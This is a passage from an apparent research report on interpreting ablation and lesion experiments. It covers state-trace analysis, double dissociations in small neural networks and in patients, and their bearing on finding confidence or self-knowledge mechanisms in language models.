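1. Ablate one site at several strengths and score the network on the same questions each time.
2. Plot each run as a point, with accuracy on one axis and AUROC on the other.
3. Do the same at another site.
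4. Check whether a single curve that never falls could pass through all the points, within their margins of error.

Suppose the results are these:

| Ablation | Feature strength left | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Site A | 60% | 71% | 0.68 |
| Site A | 30% | 66% | 0.62 |
| Site A | 0% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Site B | 0% | 60% | 0.80 |

The results from the intact network and the three ablation runs at site A all lie on one rising curve, so one resource could produce them if a moderate loss of it impairs confidence but barely affects answering. The lightest ablation looks like a dissociation because it lowers accuracy by only one point and AUROC by 0.12, but complete ablation lowers accuracy by 22 points.

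Site B does not fit a one-resource account. Its accuracy is lower than site A's at 30% strength, which would mean that less of the resource is left, but its AUROC is higher, which would mean that more is left. No rising curve passes through both points, and with 1,000 questions the gaps are well outside the margin of error. If site B had given an AUROC of 0.59, its point would have fit the same curve as the others.

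When the gaps are smaller, the researcher needs a formal test. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) uses one that fits the closest monotonic curve to the data and compares the misfit with the misfit in data simulated from a single quantity. The two sets of points also have to overlap in range. If every point from site B had an accuracy below 50% and an AUROC below 0.55, the same curve could continue down through them.

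Psychologists have drawn such plots for human confidence. Busey, Tunnicliff and colleagues (2000), in *Accounts of the confidence-accuracy relation in recognition memory*, showed 108 students photographs of bald men for between 230 and 930 milliseconds. After each face, the students spent 15 seconds rehearsing it or doing arithmetic, then rated how sure they were that they would recognise it later. In the test, they also rated their confidence in each answer after giving it. The researchers plotted accuracy against average confidence, with separate curves for rehearsed and unrehearsed faces. The curves coincided for ratings made after the answer, so a single quantity such as memory strength could explain both accuracy and confidence. The curves for the predictions separated because, at equal accuracy, students had been more confident about the faces they had rehearsed, which suggests that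 they overestimated how much rehearsal helps.

In *Different Confidence-Accuracy Relationships for Feature-Based and Familiarity-Based Memories*, Reinitz, Peria and colleagues showed 120 students photographs of scenes, half of which tended to contain a memorable detail. Accuracy and confidence were both higher for those scenes, and both rose with viewing time, so ordinary graphs did not show a dissociation. But when confidence was plotted against accuracy, the two kinds of scene formed separate curves, with higher confidence at any given level of accuracy for scenes with a memorable detail. Reinitz and colleagues conclude that confidence and accuracy depend on different information. However, the plots use average confidence, so the curves could also separate because students had a looser standard for feeling "sure" about such scenes.

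### What a point off the curve leaves open

The site B result refutes the idea that a single quantity raises both scores. The second quantity may still have nothing to do with confidence. As in the earlier example, suppose the network's confidence is always high on the easy half of the questions and low on the hard half. If the intact network gets 96% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones right, its overall accuracy is 72% and its AUROC is 0.80, as in the top row. If the ablation at site B changes the accuracies on the two halves to 89% and 31%, overall accuracy falls to 60% and AUROC stays at 0.80. If the lightest ablation at site A changes them to 86% and 56%, overall accuracy is 71% and AUROC falls to 0.68. The other two rows can be reproduced in the same way, so the whole plot could arise without any confidence value changing. The experimenter should therefore check whether confidence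 changed.

Psychologists have a related worry about averaging over people and test items. Pratte and Rouder (2012) developed a state-trace test that avoids this averaging and applied it to recollection and familiarity, which many researchers regard as separate memory processes. Estimates of the two rose and fell together across their experiments, and a single process explained the data more simply.

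The assumption that curves never fall can also be challenged. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, give the example of a person who divides attention between two properties of an object, such as its size and its colour. As more attention goes to size, performance keeps improving on a task that depends only on size, but on a task that depends on both properties it improves until the split is even and then gets worse. A plot of the second score against the first therefore rises and then falls, even though only the division of attention has changed.

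Calibration error behaves the same way. Larger logits make a well-calibrated model overconfident and smaller ones make it underconfident, and both raise the error. Calibration error is therefore a poor choice of axis, and AUROC and average confidence are safer.

Psychologists most want to learn the number of mental systems from a state-trace plot, but the method is weakest at finding this number. Ashby and Bamber consider a cannonball whose flight depends on two quantities, so that plotting its height, range and time in the air gives a two-dimensional surface. One observer says that the flight is a single process because Newton's laws explain all of it. Another counts two processes, one that sets the initial speed and one that sets the direction. A third also counts two, the horizontal and vertical motions. All three views are reasonable, and the plot cannot be used to choose between them.

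Ashby and Bamber define a single system as one in which any change that affects one task affects the other too. They also prove that if a plot has no exactly horizontal or vertical stretches, then some single-system model and some multiple-system model will both reproduce it. The step from the intact network to site B looks horizontal, since AUROC stays at 0.80, but no experiment of realistic size could distinguish a horizontal line from one with a very slight slope.

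Simulations with networks whose design is fully known support the same point. In *State-Trace Analysis*, Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) trained small recurrent networks, which feed their earlier activity back in as input, to predict two kinds of sequence, and plotted progress on one kind against progress on the other. Networks with a learning rate of 0.15 followed one curve and networks with a learning rate of 0.4 followed another, although their design was otherwise identical. When the researchers removed the recurrence and left only one layer of trainable weights, both learning rates gave the same curve. Most psychologists would call the recurrent network one system, so two curves can reflect processes within a single system. Yeates and colleagues add that a single curve doesn't prove there is only one process, because a change may affect several processes equally.

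Single dissociations also cause confusion. Stephens and colleagues reanalysed experiments from nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning that other psychologists had cited as evidence for two kinds of thinking or learning. In one experiment, people judged whether arguments were valid. Under time pressure, their judgments depended less on an argument's logic and more on how believable its conclusion was. When the scores with time pressure were plotted against the scores without it, they lay close to a single rising curve. Stephens and colleagues found the same for many of the other results and concluded that the dissociations "disappear". Ashby and Bamber reply that a single rising curve rules out a double dissociation but is compatible with single ones, which are what the 28 category-learning papers had predicted. Both points apply to site A, where light damage lowers AUROC with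 almost no loss of accuracy. This effect is real, but it is not evidence against a single resource.

Critics and defenders of state-trace analysis have moved closer together. Ashby argued in *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool for assessing the number of cognitive systems?* that no plot supports any inference about the number of systems, or even the number of quantities that vary. *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool* replied that the method depends only on nearly universal assumptions about measurement and clearly improves on looking for dissociations. Ashby and Bamber now call it the best available way to count the quantities that vary, as long as different settings of those quantities give different scores and small changes in the settings change the scores only slightly. They also suggest adding a third score to distinguish two varying quantities from three or more.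 This is easy for a network, because a researcher can plot accuracy, AUROC and average confidence from the same runs.

### The trouble with calibration as the reverse case

A double dissociation between calibration and accuracy requires one case where calibration worsens but accuracy doesn't, and another where accuracy falls but calibration survives because confidence falls by a similar amount. But confidence may fall with accuracy because both depend on the same signal, so the second case doesn't by itself show that they rely on separate circuits.

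Suppose a network chooses between two options by adding up four independent clues of equal strength, and also uses the total to set its confidence. If it weighs the clues correctly, the total gives the right odds for each option. Each clue alone has a d′ of 1, and because the squares of d′ add up for independent clues, all four together have a d′ of 2. The network is right 84% of the time, and its average confidence is 84%. Ablating three of the clues lowers accuracy to 69%. Average confidence also falls to 69%, because the remaining clue still gives the right odds. Calibration is perfect before and after the ablation, although a single signal determines both choice and confidence.

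A shared signal can also become badly calibrated. Suppose the ablation leaves all four clues in place but adds enough noise to their total to lower accuracy to 69%. The noise makes the totals more extreme, and average confidence rises to about 88%. So even in a network with one signal, the kind of damage determines whether confidence stays calibrated when accuracy falls.

AUROC gives a clearer test. It falls from 0.80 to 0.66 in the first-order network that loses three clues, although that network stays calibrated. Fleming and Daw's second-order model has an actor and a confidence-rater. If both have noise of standard deviation 1 and their errors are independent, the actor is right 84% of the time and the rater's confidence has an AUROC of 0.92. Doubling the actor's noise lowers accuracy to 69%, but the AUROC remains 0.92 because it depends only on how accurately the rater perceives the stimulus.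 Unlike the first-order network, the rater becomes less well calibrated, unless it is updated to treat the actor's choices as less reliable.

The table sets out what the two accounts predict if the mix of easy and hard questions stays the same.

| Accuracy | AUROC | First-order account | Second-order account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Expected if the ablation misses the shared signal. Calibration can still worsen through a change of scale. | Expected if the ablation misses both the choice and the evaluation. Calibration can still worsen through a change of scale. |
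| Holds | Falls | Possible if the ablation damages the step that turns the signal into confidence. | Expected if the ablation removes information that only the evaluation uses. |
| Falls | Falls | Expected if the ablation weakens the shared signal. Calibration may hold. | Expected if the ablation removes information that both the choice and the evaluation use. |
| Falls | Holds | Not expected. | Expected if the ablation damages the choice and spares the evaluation. |

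Researchers are most likely to present the result in the second row as evidence of a self-knowledge mechanism, but a first-order account also allows it. A network could use a separate part to read its confidence from the same signal that selected the answer. Damage to that part would lower AUROC without changing the answers. A loss of accuracy with no loss of AUROC is much harder to explain with one signal, so an experimenter who wants to show separate signals should look for that result.

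### What a double dissociation is worth

Teuber wrote that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof" that a function is specific to one region. By 1968 the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz was describing it as logically insufficient for that inference. Later critics went further, in papers titled *Why double dissociations don't mean much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) and *What do double dissociations prove?* (Van Orden, Pennington and Stone, 2001). Some of the doubt came from computer simulations. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* describes damage to small networks that had learned two tasks, and *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* questions the idea that a mind must be made of discrete components.

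Davies replies that neuropsychologists never relied on the rule of deduction that these criticisms target. No evidence logically entails the theory that explains it, and Davies notes that nobody writes papers dismissing reaction times for that reason. On this view, the argument from a double dissociation is an inference to the best explanation, in which researchers favour the available theory that best accounts for the patients along with everything else they know. Max Coltheart, a leading cognitive neuropsychologist, likewise said that the purpose of studying patients is to test models of normal cognition by how well they explain precise patterns of impairment.

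Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, doubts that separate systems are usually the best explanation of a double dissociation. People digest prawns and peanuts in the same system, apart from some small chemical differences. Yet one person can be allergic to prawns but able to eat peanuts, while another is allergic to peanuts but able to eat prawns. Someone who knew nothing about anatomy might wrongly conclude from these two people that each food has its own digestive system.

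Davies can accept this example because the inference never required two completely separate systems. A double dissociation indicates that each task uses some component the other doesn't, even if the two share most of their components. The small chemical differences are separate components in the weakest sense. Chater argues that such components may be a tiny fraction of the whole, which is a reason not to call a feature in a network "the self-knowledge circuit" just because ablating it impairs confidence.

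Chater's other examples don't involve even a small specialised part. A javelin thrower and a shot-putter both get blisters, in different places on the hand. Each can still perform the other's event fairly well, though both events use the whole hand. Davies makes the general point that if two tasks both use two modules but depend on them to different degrees, partial damage to each module can produce a double dissociation. In Shallice's own example, one patient sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another has the opposite problem, yet the cells that serve the two positions belong to one continuous system rather than separate modules.

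Chater also considers back-up strategies. Two tasks that normally use the same components can show a double dissociation if damage to each component leaves a substitute for only one task, and a different task each time. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the right hand and the legs. An injured right hand ruins writing but not fruit-picking, because the left hand can take over. Injured legs ruin fruit-picking but not writing, because a person can write from a chair.

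Both sides think evidence from patients has some value. Davies gives an example from memory research. In the 1960s the dominant model held that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. This was consistent with the patient HM, who could repeat six digits after surgery on both temporal lobes but could not commit new events to long-term memory. But the patient KF, who could recall only the first of two spoken digits after a head injury, still formed long-term memories normally. Shallice at first thought such a case was theoretically impossible. Because the model could not explain it, researchers moved towards models in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

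The main evidence here was a single dissociation, KF's own scores, because the dominant model ruled that pattern out. Chater agrees that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence when whole classes of model cannot reproduce it, and cites patients who read words well but not invented words, a pattern that is hard to produce in some neural network models of reading. But Chater rejects a general principle for inferring modules from double dissociations.

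The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a different difficulty in 1994, arguing that patterns of impairment may not be enough to identify the correct architecture even in principle. Davies answers that they only need to support some competing theories more than others. But the best explanation is only the best of those that researchers have thought of, so evidence that favors a theory of separate signals over one poor alternative doesn't support it much.

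Machery, in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2012), defends dissociations by arguing that they are a better basis than brain activity for inferring the structure of the mind. Chater had already made the corresponding criticism of brain imaging, that two tasks may produce different "hot spots" of activity because they use the same machinery to different degrees. Machery's comparison can therefore be correct even if Chater is right about both methods.

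## Damage to small networks whose structure is known

Researchers can't check whether a double dissociation has led them to the right conclusion about a patient's brain, because nobody knows the brain's true structure. Connectionists, psychologists who model the mind with networks of simple units, can run this check on small networks. They train a network that has no built-in division between two tasks, remove some of its units or connections, and count the errors on each task. If a double dissociation still appears, inferring separate modules from it is wrong.

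Most of these networks have three layers. Input units hold the question, output units hold the answer, and a layer of hidden units connects them. Each hidden or output unit multiplies the activity of every unit in the layer below by a connection weight, adds up the results, and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.

### Rules and exceptions in one network

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs to copy strings of eight binary digits. But when the first four digits were all 1 or all 0, the network had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions, and both kinds passed through the same hidden layer. These are some of the strongest dissociations that appeared when they damaged it:

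| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All weights scaled by one factor | 0% | 97% |
| Noise added to the weights | 21% | 84% |
| One hidden unit removed | 1% | 50% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50% | 25% |
| One input connection removed | 0.4% | 50% |
| A different input connection removed | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows form a complete crossover. Without one connection, the network failed on half the exceptions but only one rule string. Without the other, it got every exception right but failed on 93 rule strings. A neuropsychologist who saw two patients like this would probably propose separate routes for rules and exceptions.

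The network has no such routes, but it is very small. Its sixteen hidden units are only twice the minimum for this task, so a few units and connections strongly influence the output. Losing one can cause a dissociation even though, as Bullinaria and Chater stress, that unit or connection has no identifiable function of its own.

They also looked for dissociations in 10,000 untrained networks with random weights. At a significance level of 0.01, about 100 of these should have shown a difference between rule strings and exceptions by chance, but 806 did. On another task, based on whether the number of 1s was odd or even, dissociations were much rarer than chance would predict. The likely reason is that the significance test treats each string as an independent trial, but all the strings pass through the same weights, so their errors are related. The same problem arises when a researcher tests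 one ablated language model on 1,000 questions. An interval computed from those questions reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of ablation, which is why random ablations are an important control.

### Why regular items survive more damage

Bullinaria and Chater at first left open whether larger networks would behave the same way, then reported in 1995 that they did not. Bullinaria reviews and extends that work, concluding that the double dissociations always became single ones as the networks became more distributed, with each unit having only a small influence on the output. The networks lost the exceptions and kept the rules, whether the damage removed units or connections, shrank all the weights, or added noise to them.

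This pattern comes from training. Bullinaria took a partly trained reading network and measured its error on the word "tint" while training it further on other words. Training on "dint" reduced the error on "tint", because both words need the same weight changes for "-int". Training on "pint" increased it, and training on "comb" made little difference. Over a whole vocabulary, regular words reinforce each other's training, while irregular words need weight changes that conflict with those their neighbours need. Frequent words also have an advantage, because the network is trained on them more often.

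As training continues, the summed input to each output unit moves away from zero. Bullinaria counted an output as correct when this sum was beyond 2.2 in the right direction, which puts the unit's activity above 0.9 or below 0.1. Suppose the sum is 8 for a regular item and 4 for an irregular one, so both are correct. If damage halves the sums to 4 and 2, only the regular item is still correct. Damage therefore usually causes errors first on the items that the network learned last.

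This suggests one reason confidence reports might be more vulnerable to damage than answers. Language models are trained far more on predicting text than on stating how likely an answer is to be correct, so their confidence reports may have smaller margins than their answers.

### How large a network has to be

Bullinaria proposes a way to check whether a network is distributed enough. If hidden unit $j$ has activity $h_j$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ to output unit $i$, its share of that output's total input is

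$$C_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}h_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}h_k}$$

An output sum of 5 might consist of contributions of 12, −9 and 2. Removing the unit that contributes 12 changes the sum to −7 and reverses the answer. If the same 5 comes from 100 contributions of about 0.05 each, removing any one of them has almost no effect. In Bullinaria's networks with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total, while with 100 hidden units very few were. Bullinaria concludes that avoiding these small-network artefacts can require tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

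Large networks have the opposite problem, because random damage may fail to reveal modules that exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which long multiplication and long division each have 100 units of their own and share the other 200. Removing 10 units at random would leave the division module untouched about 5% of the time, but removing 40 would do so only about five times in a million. Large random lesions would impair both tasks almost every time, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that there were no modules. Targeted ablation avoids this problem only if the researcher already has a good idea of which units belong together.

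The right answer may also not be known in advance. The experimenter knows how the units are connected, but training could still have divided them into groups with different jobs. Bullinaria and Chater point out that such groups would be hard to find in a large network without looking for double dissociations. A double dissociation there could be either a false positive or a sign that modules had formed during learning.

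### A thousand lesions of equal size

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) looked at how much the effects of damage vary. Their network had 200 hidden units and learned the plurals of 2,280 English nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They made 1,065 separate lesions to one trained network, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. They expressed the scores as percentages of the undamaged network's performance.

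The scores for each type of word formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. Some lesions spared irregular nouns and impaired regular verbs, and others did the reverse, even though all the lesions were equally severe and the network had only one route. Juola and Plunkett argue that published case studies may come from the tails of such a distribution, because most patients with head injuries show no striking pattern and researchers don't write papers about them.

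Some of the spread probably arises because there were only 26 irregular nouns, of which the undamaged network got 20 right. If each of those 20 had an independent 70% chance of surviving a lesion, the scores from 1,065 lesions would range from about 35% to nearly 100% by luck alone. So these results are compatible with Bullinaria's: regular words did better than irregular ones on average, and the double dissociations came from extreme cases. A researcher who ablates thousands of features and reports the most selective one is also selecting an extreme case.

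### Concrete and abstract words

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reported a double dissociation that didn't depend on a few unusual lesions. It concerned two patients with deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people may read "forest" as "tree". Patient PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while patient CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones.

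The network, which Plaut had built with Shallice, pronounced 40 words by first computing their meanings. According to Bullinaria, letters activated a layer of hidden units, which activated units representing 98 features of meaning. A feature might describe an object's size or use, for example. Clean-up units exchanged activity with the meaning units over several cycles until a rough meaning settled into that of a known word. Concrete words had more features than abstract words.

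Removing direct connections, which run between the letters and the hidden units, mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, as in patient PW. Removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words, as in patient CAV. Concrete words relied more on clean-up because their many features supported one another, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, so neither set was dedicated to one kind.

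These were average effects. Plaut also found that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit (described in Malharin and Magnuson, 2023, *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*). The site of the damage changed the odds of each deficit, but the deficit in a single network was poor evidence of where the damage was. Plaut therefore warned against relying on single cases.

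Malharin and Magnuson repeated the test with a simpler network that mapped the sounds of 80 words directly onto meanings. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. Damage to the connections between sound and meaning produced double dissociations at every level of severity. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced deficits only for concrete words. Lesions at the first site would therefore mislead someone looking for modules. Lesions at the second site reveal a real but partial division of labour.

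A related network, when damaged, settled after an average of 127 cycles when it made a visual error, mistaking one word for another that looks like it, and 139 cycles when it made an error of meaning. Patient PW was more confident about visual errors than about errors of meaning. If slow settling causes low confidence, the network can reproduce PW's pattern without a separate monitor. However, the settling times for the two kinds of error overlapped heavily, and the simulation did not establish that people judge their confidence this way.

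Bullinaria accepts Plaut's results but thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The philosopher Jerry Fodor defines a module as innate, hard-wired and closed to most outside information, while Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that researchers stop using the word and describe what their models do. In this report's terms, Plaut's two pathways are separate parts, because damage to them has different effects, but neither is a dedicated mechanism.

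### A crossover in a distributed network

Bullinaria also found a counterexample to the rule that distributed networks produce only single dissociations. It began with Virginia Marchman's puzzling 1993 report that damage to a network trained on English past tenses impaired its performance on regular verbs more than on irregular ones. Marchman had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often, and Bullinaria argues that their frequency outweighed their irregularity.

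To test this, Bullinaria trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, varying how often the irregular ones appeared. Adjusting this frequency could produce almost any dissociation. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent, the two advantages nearly balanced. Light damage then mostly impaired the regular items, while heavy damage mostly impaired the irregular ones.

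With one kind of damage, a reversal like this may be only a resource artefact, since the more heavily damaged network can be worse at both tasks. But removing hidden units and removing connections impaired regular and irregular items at different rates. By choosing the right amount of each kind of damage, Bullinaria could produce a true crossover, in which one damaged network was better on regular items and the other on irregular items.

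This doesn't contradict the proof that a single resource cannot produce a crossover, because the two kinds of damage did not reduce a single quantity. It does mean the second quantity can come from the experimenter's methods. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) note that modellers have often assumed that removing units, removing connections, scaling weights and adding noise are equivalent. If a researcher sets a feature to zero at one site in a language model and adds noise at another, a crossover between accuracy and AUROC may come from the difference in method, so the researcher should apply both methods at both sites.

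Bullinaria says this crossover requires a careful balance, and asks whether that balance is unnatural. It may be less unnatural in language, where irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often. Self-knowledge could involve a similar confound if a model's confidence is most informative on questions about familiar topics.

### Retraining after damage

All these networks were tested immediately after the damage, but patients usually have months to recover. Retraining can greatly enlarge a small difference. One network learned to read 2,998 one-syllable words aloud through a single route and then lost 60% of its hidden units, after which it could read fewer than 10% of any type of word. After 100 rounds of retraining on the same words, it scored between 85% and 100% on most types but only 45% on rare irregular words. When it lost 75% of the units instead, it still misread about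 half of the rare irregular words after 600 rounds but read almost all common words correctly.

This pattern resembles surface dyslexia. It arose because the surviving units relearned what was easiest to relearn, but someone who saw only the recovered network might infer that it had lost a separate route for irregular words. Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining could create, remove or reverse a dissociation in networks near the minimum size, whereas networks with plenty of spare units recovered completely.

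Ordinary ablation avoids this distortion because it leaves the remaining weights unchanged, but fine-tuning a language model after removing part of it could bring the distortion back.

### A network built with a self-model

The simulations so far test whether dissociations appear in networks without modules. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, runs the reverse check, building a separate self-assessment component and then removing it. Phua does not regard the resulting agents as conscious.

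Each agent moves around a small grid, sees a noisy cue, and reports which of two types the cue was. The agent stores information in a workspace of four memory slots, which it uses to choose its actions. A self-model receives a summary of the workspace, the agent's recurrent state (a running memory of what it has seen), and the agent's scores for its possible actions. The agent's confidence depends only on the self-model's output. Phua trained this pathway directly to predict whether the agent's report would be correct.

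Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points and tested each with the self-model's output intact and then set to zero:

| | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-model intact | 88.5% | 0.92 |
| Self-model removed | 88.2% | 0.50 |

Removing the self-model brought AUROC down to exactly 0.50 in all 20 agents. This was inevitable because the confidence output no longer received any information that varied between trials, so it stayed near 0.54 whether the agent was right or wrong. Replacing the self-model's output with noise, or shuffling it, also brought AUROC down to about 0.50. When Phua left the self-model in place and disabled the workspace, AUROC averaged 0.49 because the self-model had lost its main source of information.

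The main result is a single dissociation, although Phua calls it a double one. A double dissociation would also need damage that lowered accuracy and spared AUROC. The result shows that ablation can detect a separate part when the experimenter knows where it is, but not how often ablation would produce the same pattern in agents without such a part. To estimate that, an experimenter could train similar agents whose confidence comes directly from their action scores, search them for selective ablations in the same way, and count how many appear to have a self-model.

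The self-model is a dedicated mechanism, because in this version of the agent its output affects only confidence. But much of its input is the same information that selects the answer. Its recurrent input might contain something more, and removing the whole self-model cannot show whether it does. So a network can have a component devoted entirely to self-assessment without having a separate signal. Cutting the self-model's inputs one at a time would better test where its information comes from.

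Removing a component can also fail to reveal what it contributed during training. In another experiment, agents without a self-model fell to 75% accuracy when Phua added noise of 0.04 to the workspace. Agents trained with a self-model stayed above 75% even at 0.50, the highest noise tested, including in a version with the self-model switched off.

### A microprocessor with no part for any one game

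A well-known example of a misleading dissociation comes from a chip that engineers fully understand. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied their field's methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Many removals had no effect and many stopped all three games, but some stopped only one.

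The chip's transistors carry out general operations such as adding numbers, which Donkey Kong and Space Invaders use differently. If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, the usual inference that the chip has machinery for each game is therefore wrong.

The weakest claim still holds, because each of those transistors does affect one game and not another. The mistake is to conclude that the transistor is dedicated to that game. Ablating features in a language model could lead to the same mistake. A feature that helps the model write numbers might be essential for reporting "80% confident" and irrelevant to answering "Canberra". Ablating it would impair verbalised confidence but not accuracy on a geography quiz, even though the feature is also needed for arithmetic and dates.

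### Hits, false alarms and scale

How much a dissociation should change someone's mind depends on the test's hit rate, which is how often it finds a dissociation in networks that have the proposed mechanism, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it finds one in networks that don't. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 25% chance that a model has a dedicated self-knowledge mechanism. If the hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 30%, finding a dissociation raises that chance to 50%. If the researcher searches through features until one shows the right pattern, the false-alarm rate may also approach 90%, and the finding then leaves the chance close to 25%.

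The simulations don't give hit or false-alarm rates that anyone could apply to a language model. Phua's hits come from one design and a lesion aimed at a known target, and even then one outlying agent showed no dissociation because its AUROC was already about 0.5 with the self-model intact. The false alarms come from tasks such as copying digits and reading words, and their frequency depended on the task, the kind of damage and how the experimenters chose their cases. Both rates also depend on the claim being tested. A well-measured, repeatable dissociation is almost by definition evidence of a separate part, so false alarms for that claim come mainly from noise and selection. But even a perfectly repeatable dissociation can be a false alarm when the claim is that a mechanism is dedicated to one function, as with the microprocessor.

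Greater network size should reduce the accidental dissociations that Bullinaria and Chater saw in 1993, provided that individual units have less influence. Searching more units raises the largest effect expected by chance, but only slowly, from about 3.2 standard deviations in a search of 1,000 features to about four in a search of 16,000. A modest fall in each unit's influence would more than offset this increase.

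But Bullinaria's criterion is spare capacity, not the number of units. A language model has far more units than these networks but also far more to learn, and superposition suggests that it has little capacity to spare. Entropy neurons show that a few units can still have a large influence on confidence. Researchers can check for such an influence in a particular ablation by measuring what share of the relevant logits comes from the ablated feature. A network may also separate tasks along different directions in the same group of units, and removing whole units could miss that separation. Increasing a network's size also doesn't remove the effects of practice and regularity, which Bullinaria still found in the larger networks after the accidental double dissociations had disappeared.

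## Lesions and inactivation that change confidence in humans and animals

Neuroscientists have reported that after some lesions and inactivations, confidence becomes a worse guide to correctness but about as many answers are correct, as in the hypothetical ablation result. This could happen because the brain has lost information about whether its answers are correct, because it still has the information but can't report it, or because the person or animal is no longer motivated to act on it.

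### Dots and words after prefrontal surgery

The closest human parallel is *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014). The study included seven patients whose surgery for tumours or epilepsy had removed tissue from the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and compared them with 11 patients who had had surgery on a temporal lobe and 19 healthy people.

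In one task, two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds and participants chose the circle with more dots. In the other, they studied 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then saw pairs of words and picked the studied word from each pair. Everyone made 200 choices in each task and rated their confidence in each choice on the same scale from 1 to 6.

The dot task used a staircase, a rule that adjusts difficulty according to previous answers. The difference between the circles shrank by one dot after two correct answers in a row, which made the task harder, and grew by one dot after a mistake. In theory, accuracy settles at about 71%, where the chance of getting two answers in a row right is about half (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The three groups averaged 65% to 66%.

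A staircase holds accuracy steady even if a lesion damages perception. If surgery had made the patients worse at comparing dots, they would have received easier displays and still scored about 66%. The difficulty of their displays is therefore better evidence than their accuracy that their perception was intact. The circles differed by an average of 3.7 dots for the prefrontal patients and 3.5 for the healthy group, and the gap between these averages was not significant. The word task had no staircase, and accuracy on it did not differ significantly between the groups.

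The groups did differ in their M-ratios, which compare the information in confidence with the information available for the choice:

| Group | M-ratio for dots | M-ratio for words |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal surgery | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe surgery | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients were about as confident on average as the other participants, but their confidence in the dot task distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

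The contrast between the dot and word tasks is more informative than the contrast between confidence and accuracy. Both tasks used the same rating scale, so a patient who could no longer use the scale, or no longer cared to, should have done badly on both. The patients' ratings for words were normal, which makes both explanations unlikely. This result also counts against a general self-knowledge mechanism at this site, because the patients judged their own memory as well as healthy people did.

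This is still a single dissociation, and Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that judging one's perception may be more taxing than judging one's memory. Their healthy participants' scores are consistent with that, since their M-ratio was also lower for dots than for words. The M-ratio is also unstable at 66% accuracy, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.8, though the instability should have affected all three groups. The patients took the tests at least six months after surgery, so their judgements about memory could have suffered at first and then recovered.

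A double dissociation would need patients who judge the accuracy of their perception well but the accuracy of their memory badly. People with parietal damage are possible candidates because their confidence in their memories can change while the memories stay accurate, but this finding doesn't show how well they judge their perception.

### The dispute over prefrontal stimulation

Researchers can also temporarily disrupt a healthy brain with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the scalp delivers magnetic pulses that disturb activity in the cortex beneath it. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues used this method on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the region in Fleming's study. They gave 20 people 20 seconds of rapid bursts on each side of the head, a dose thought to suppress activity for up to 20 minutes. The same people received sham stimulation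 in another session.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, showed participants a square and a diamond for 33 milliseconds, one on each side of the screen, followed by a masking pattern. Participants reported which shape was on which side and whether their view had been "clear" or "unclear". Two staircases ran at once, one making the shapes fainter after two correct answers in a row and the other after three. These settle at about 71% and 79% accuracy, which average to the target of 75%.

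Rounis and colleagues found that real stimulation lowered meta-d′ minus d′ by about 0.4 compared with sham, while accuracy stayed at its target. But the shapes had become fainter by the second block of each session, after both real and sham stimulation. Bor and colleagues suspect that the practice trials were too easy, so the contrast was still adjusting to the right level during part of the first block. Such a drift mixes easy and hard trials within a block, and Rahnev and Fleming found that mixing difficulty levels inflates metacognition scores.

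Bor and colleagues then tried to replicate the effect in 90 people. They fixed a software bug and lengthened practice where necessary. They also replaced the sham with real stimulation at the top of the head, because prefrontal stimulation can make the face twitch and is easy to tell from a sham. Each person received stimulation at only one set of sites and rated their confidence instead of how clearly they had seen the shapes.

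They analysed 53 of the 90 people. Most of the others had a hit rate or false-alarm rate below 5% or above 95% in at least one block, which makes meta-d′ unreliable. The calculation converts rates into standard deviations, and raising a rate from 50% to 54% adds only 0.10, while going from 95% to 99% adds 0.68, so a few answers can change the score a lot when rates are extreme. The remaining people included 12 who had received prefrontal stimulation and 12 controls, and there was no sign of an impairment.

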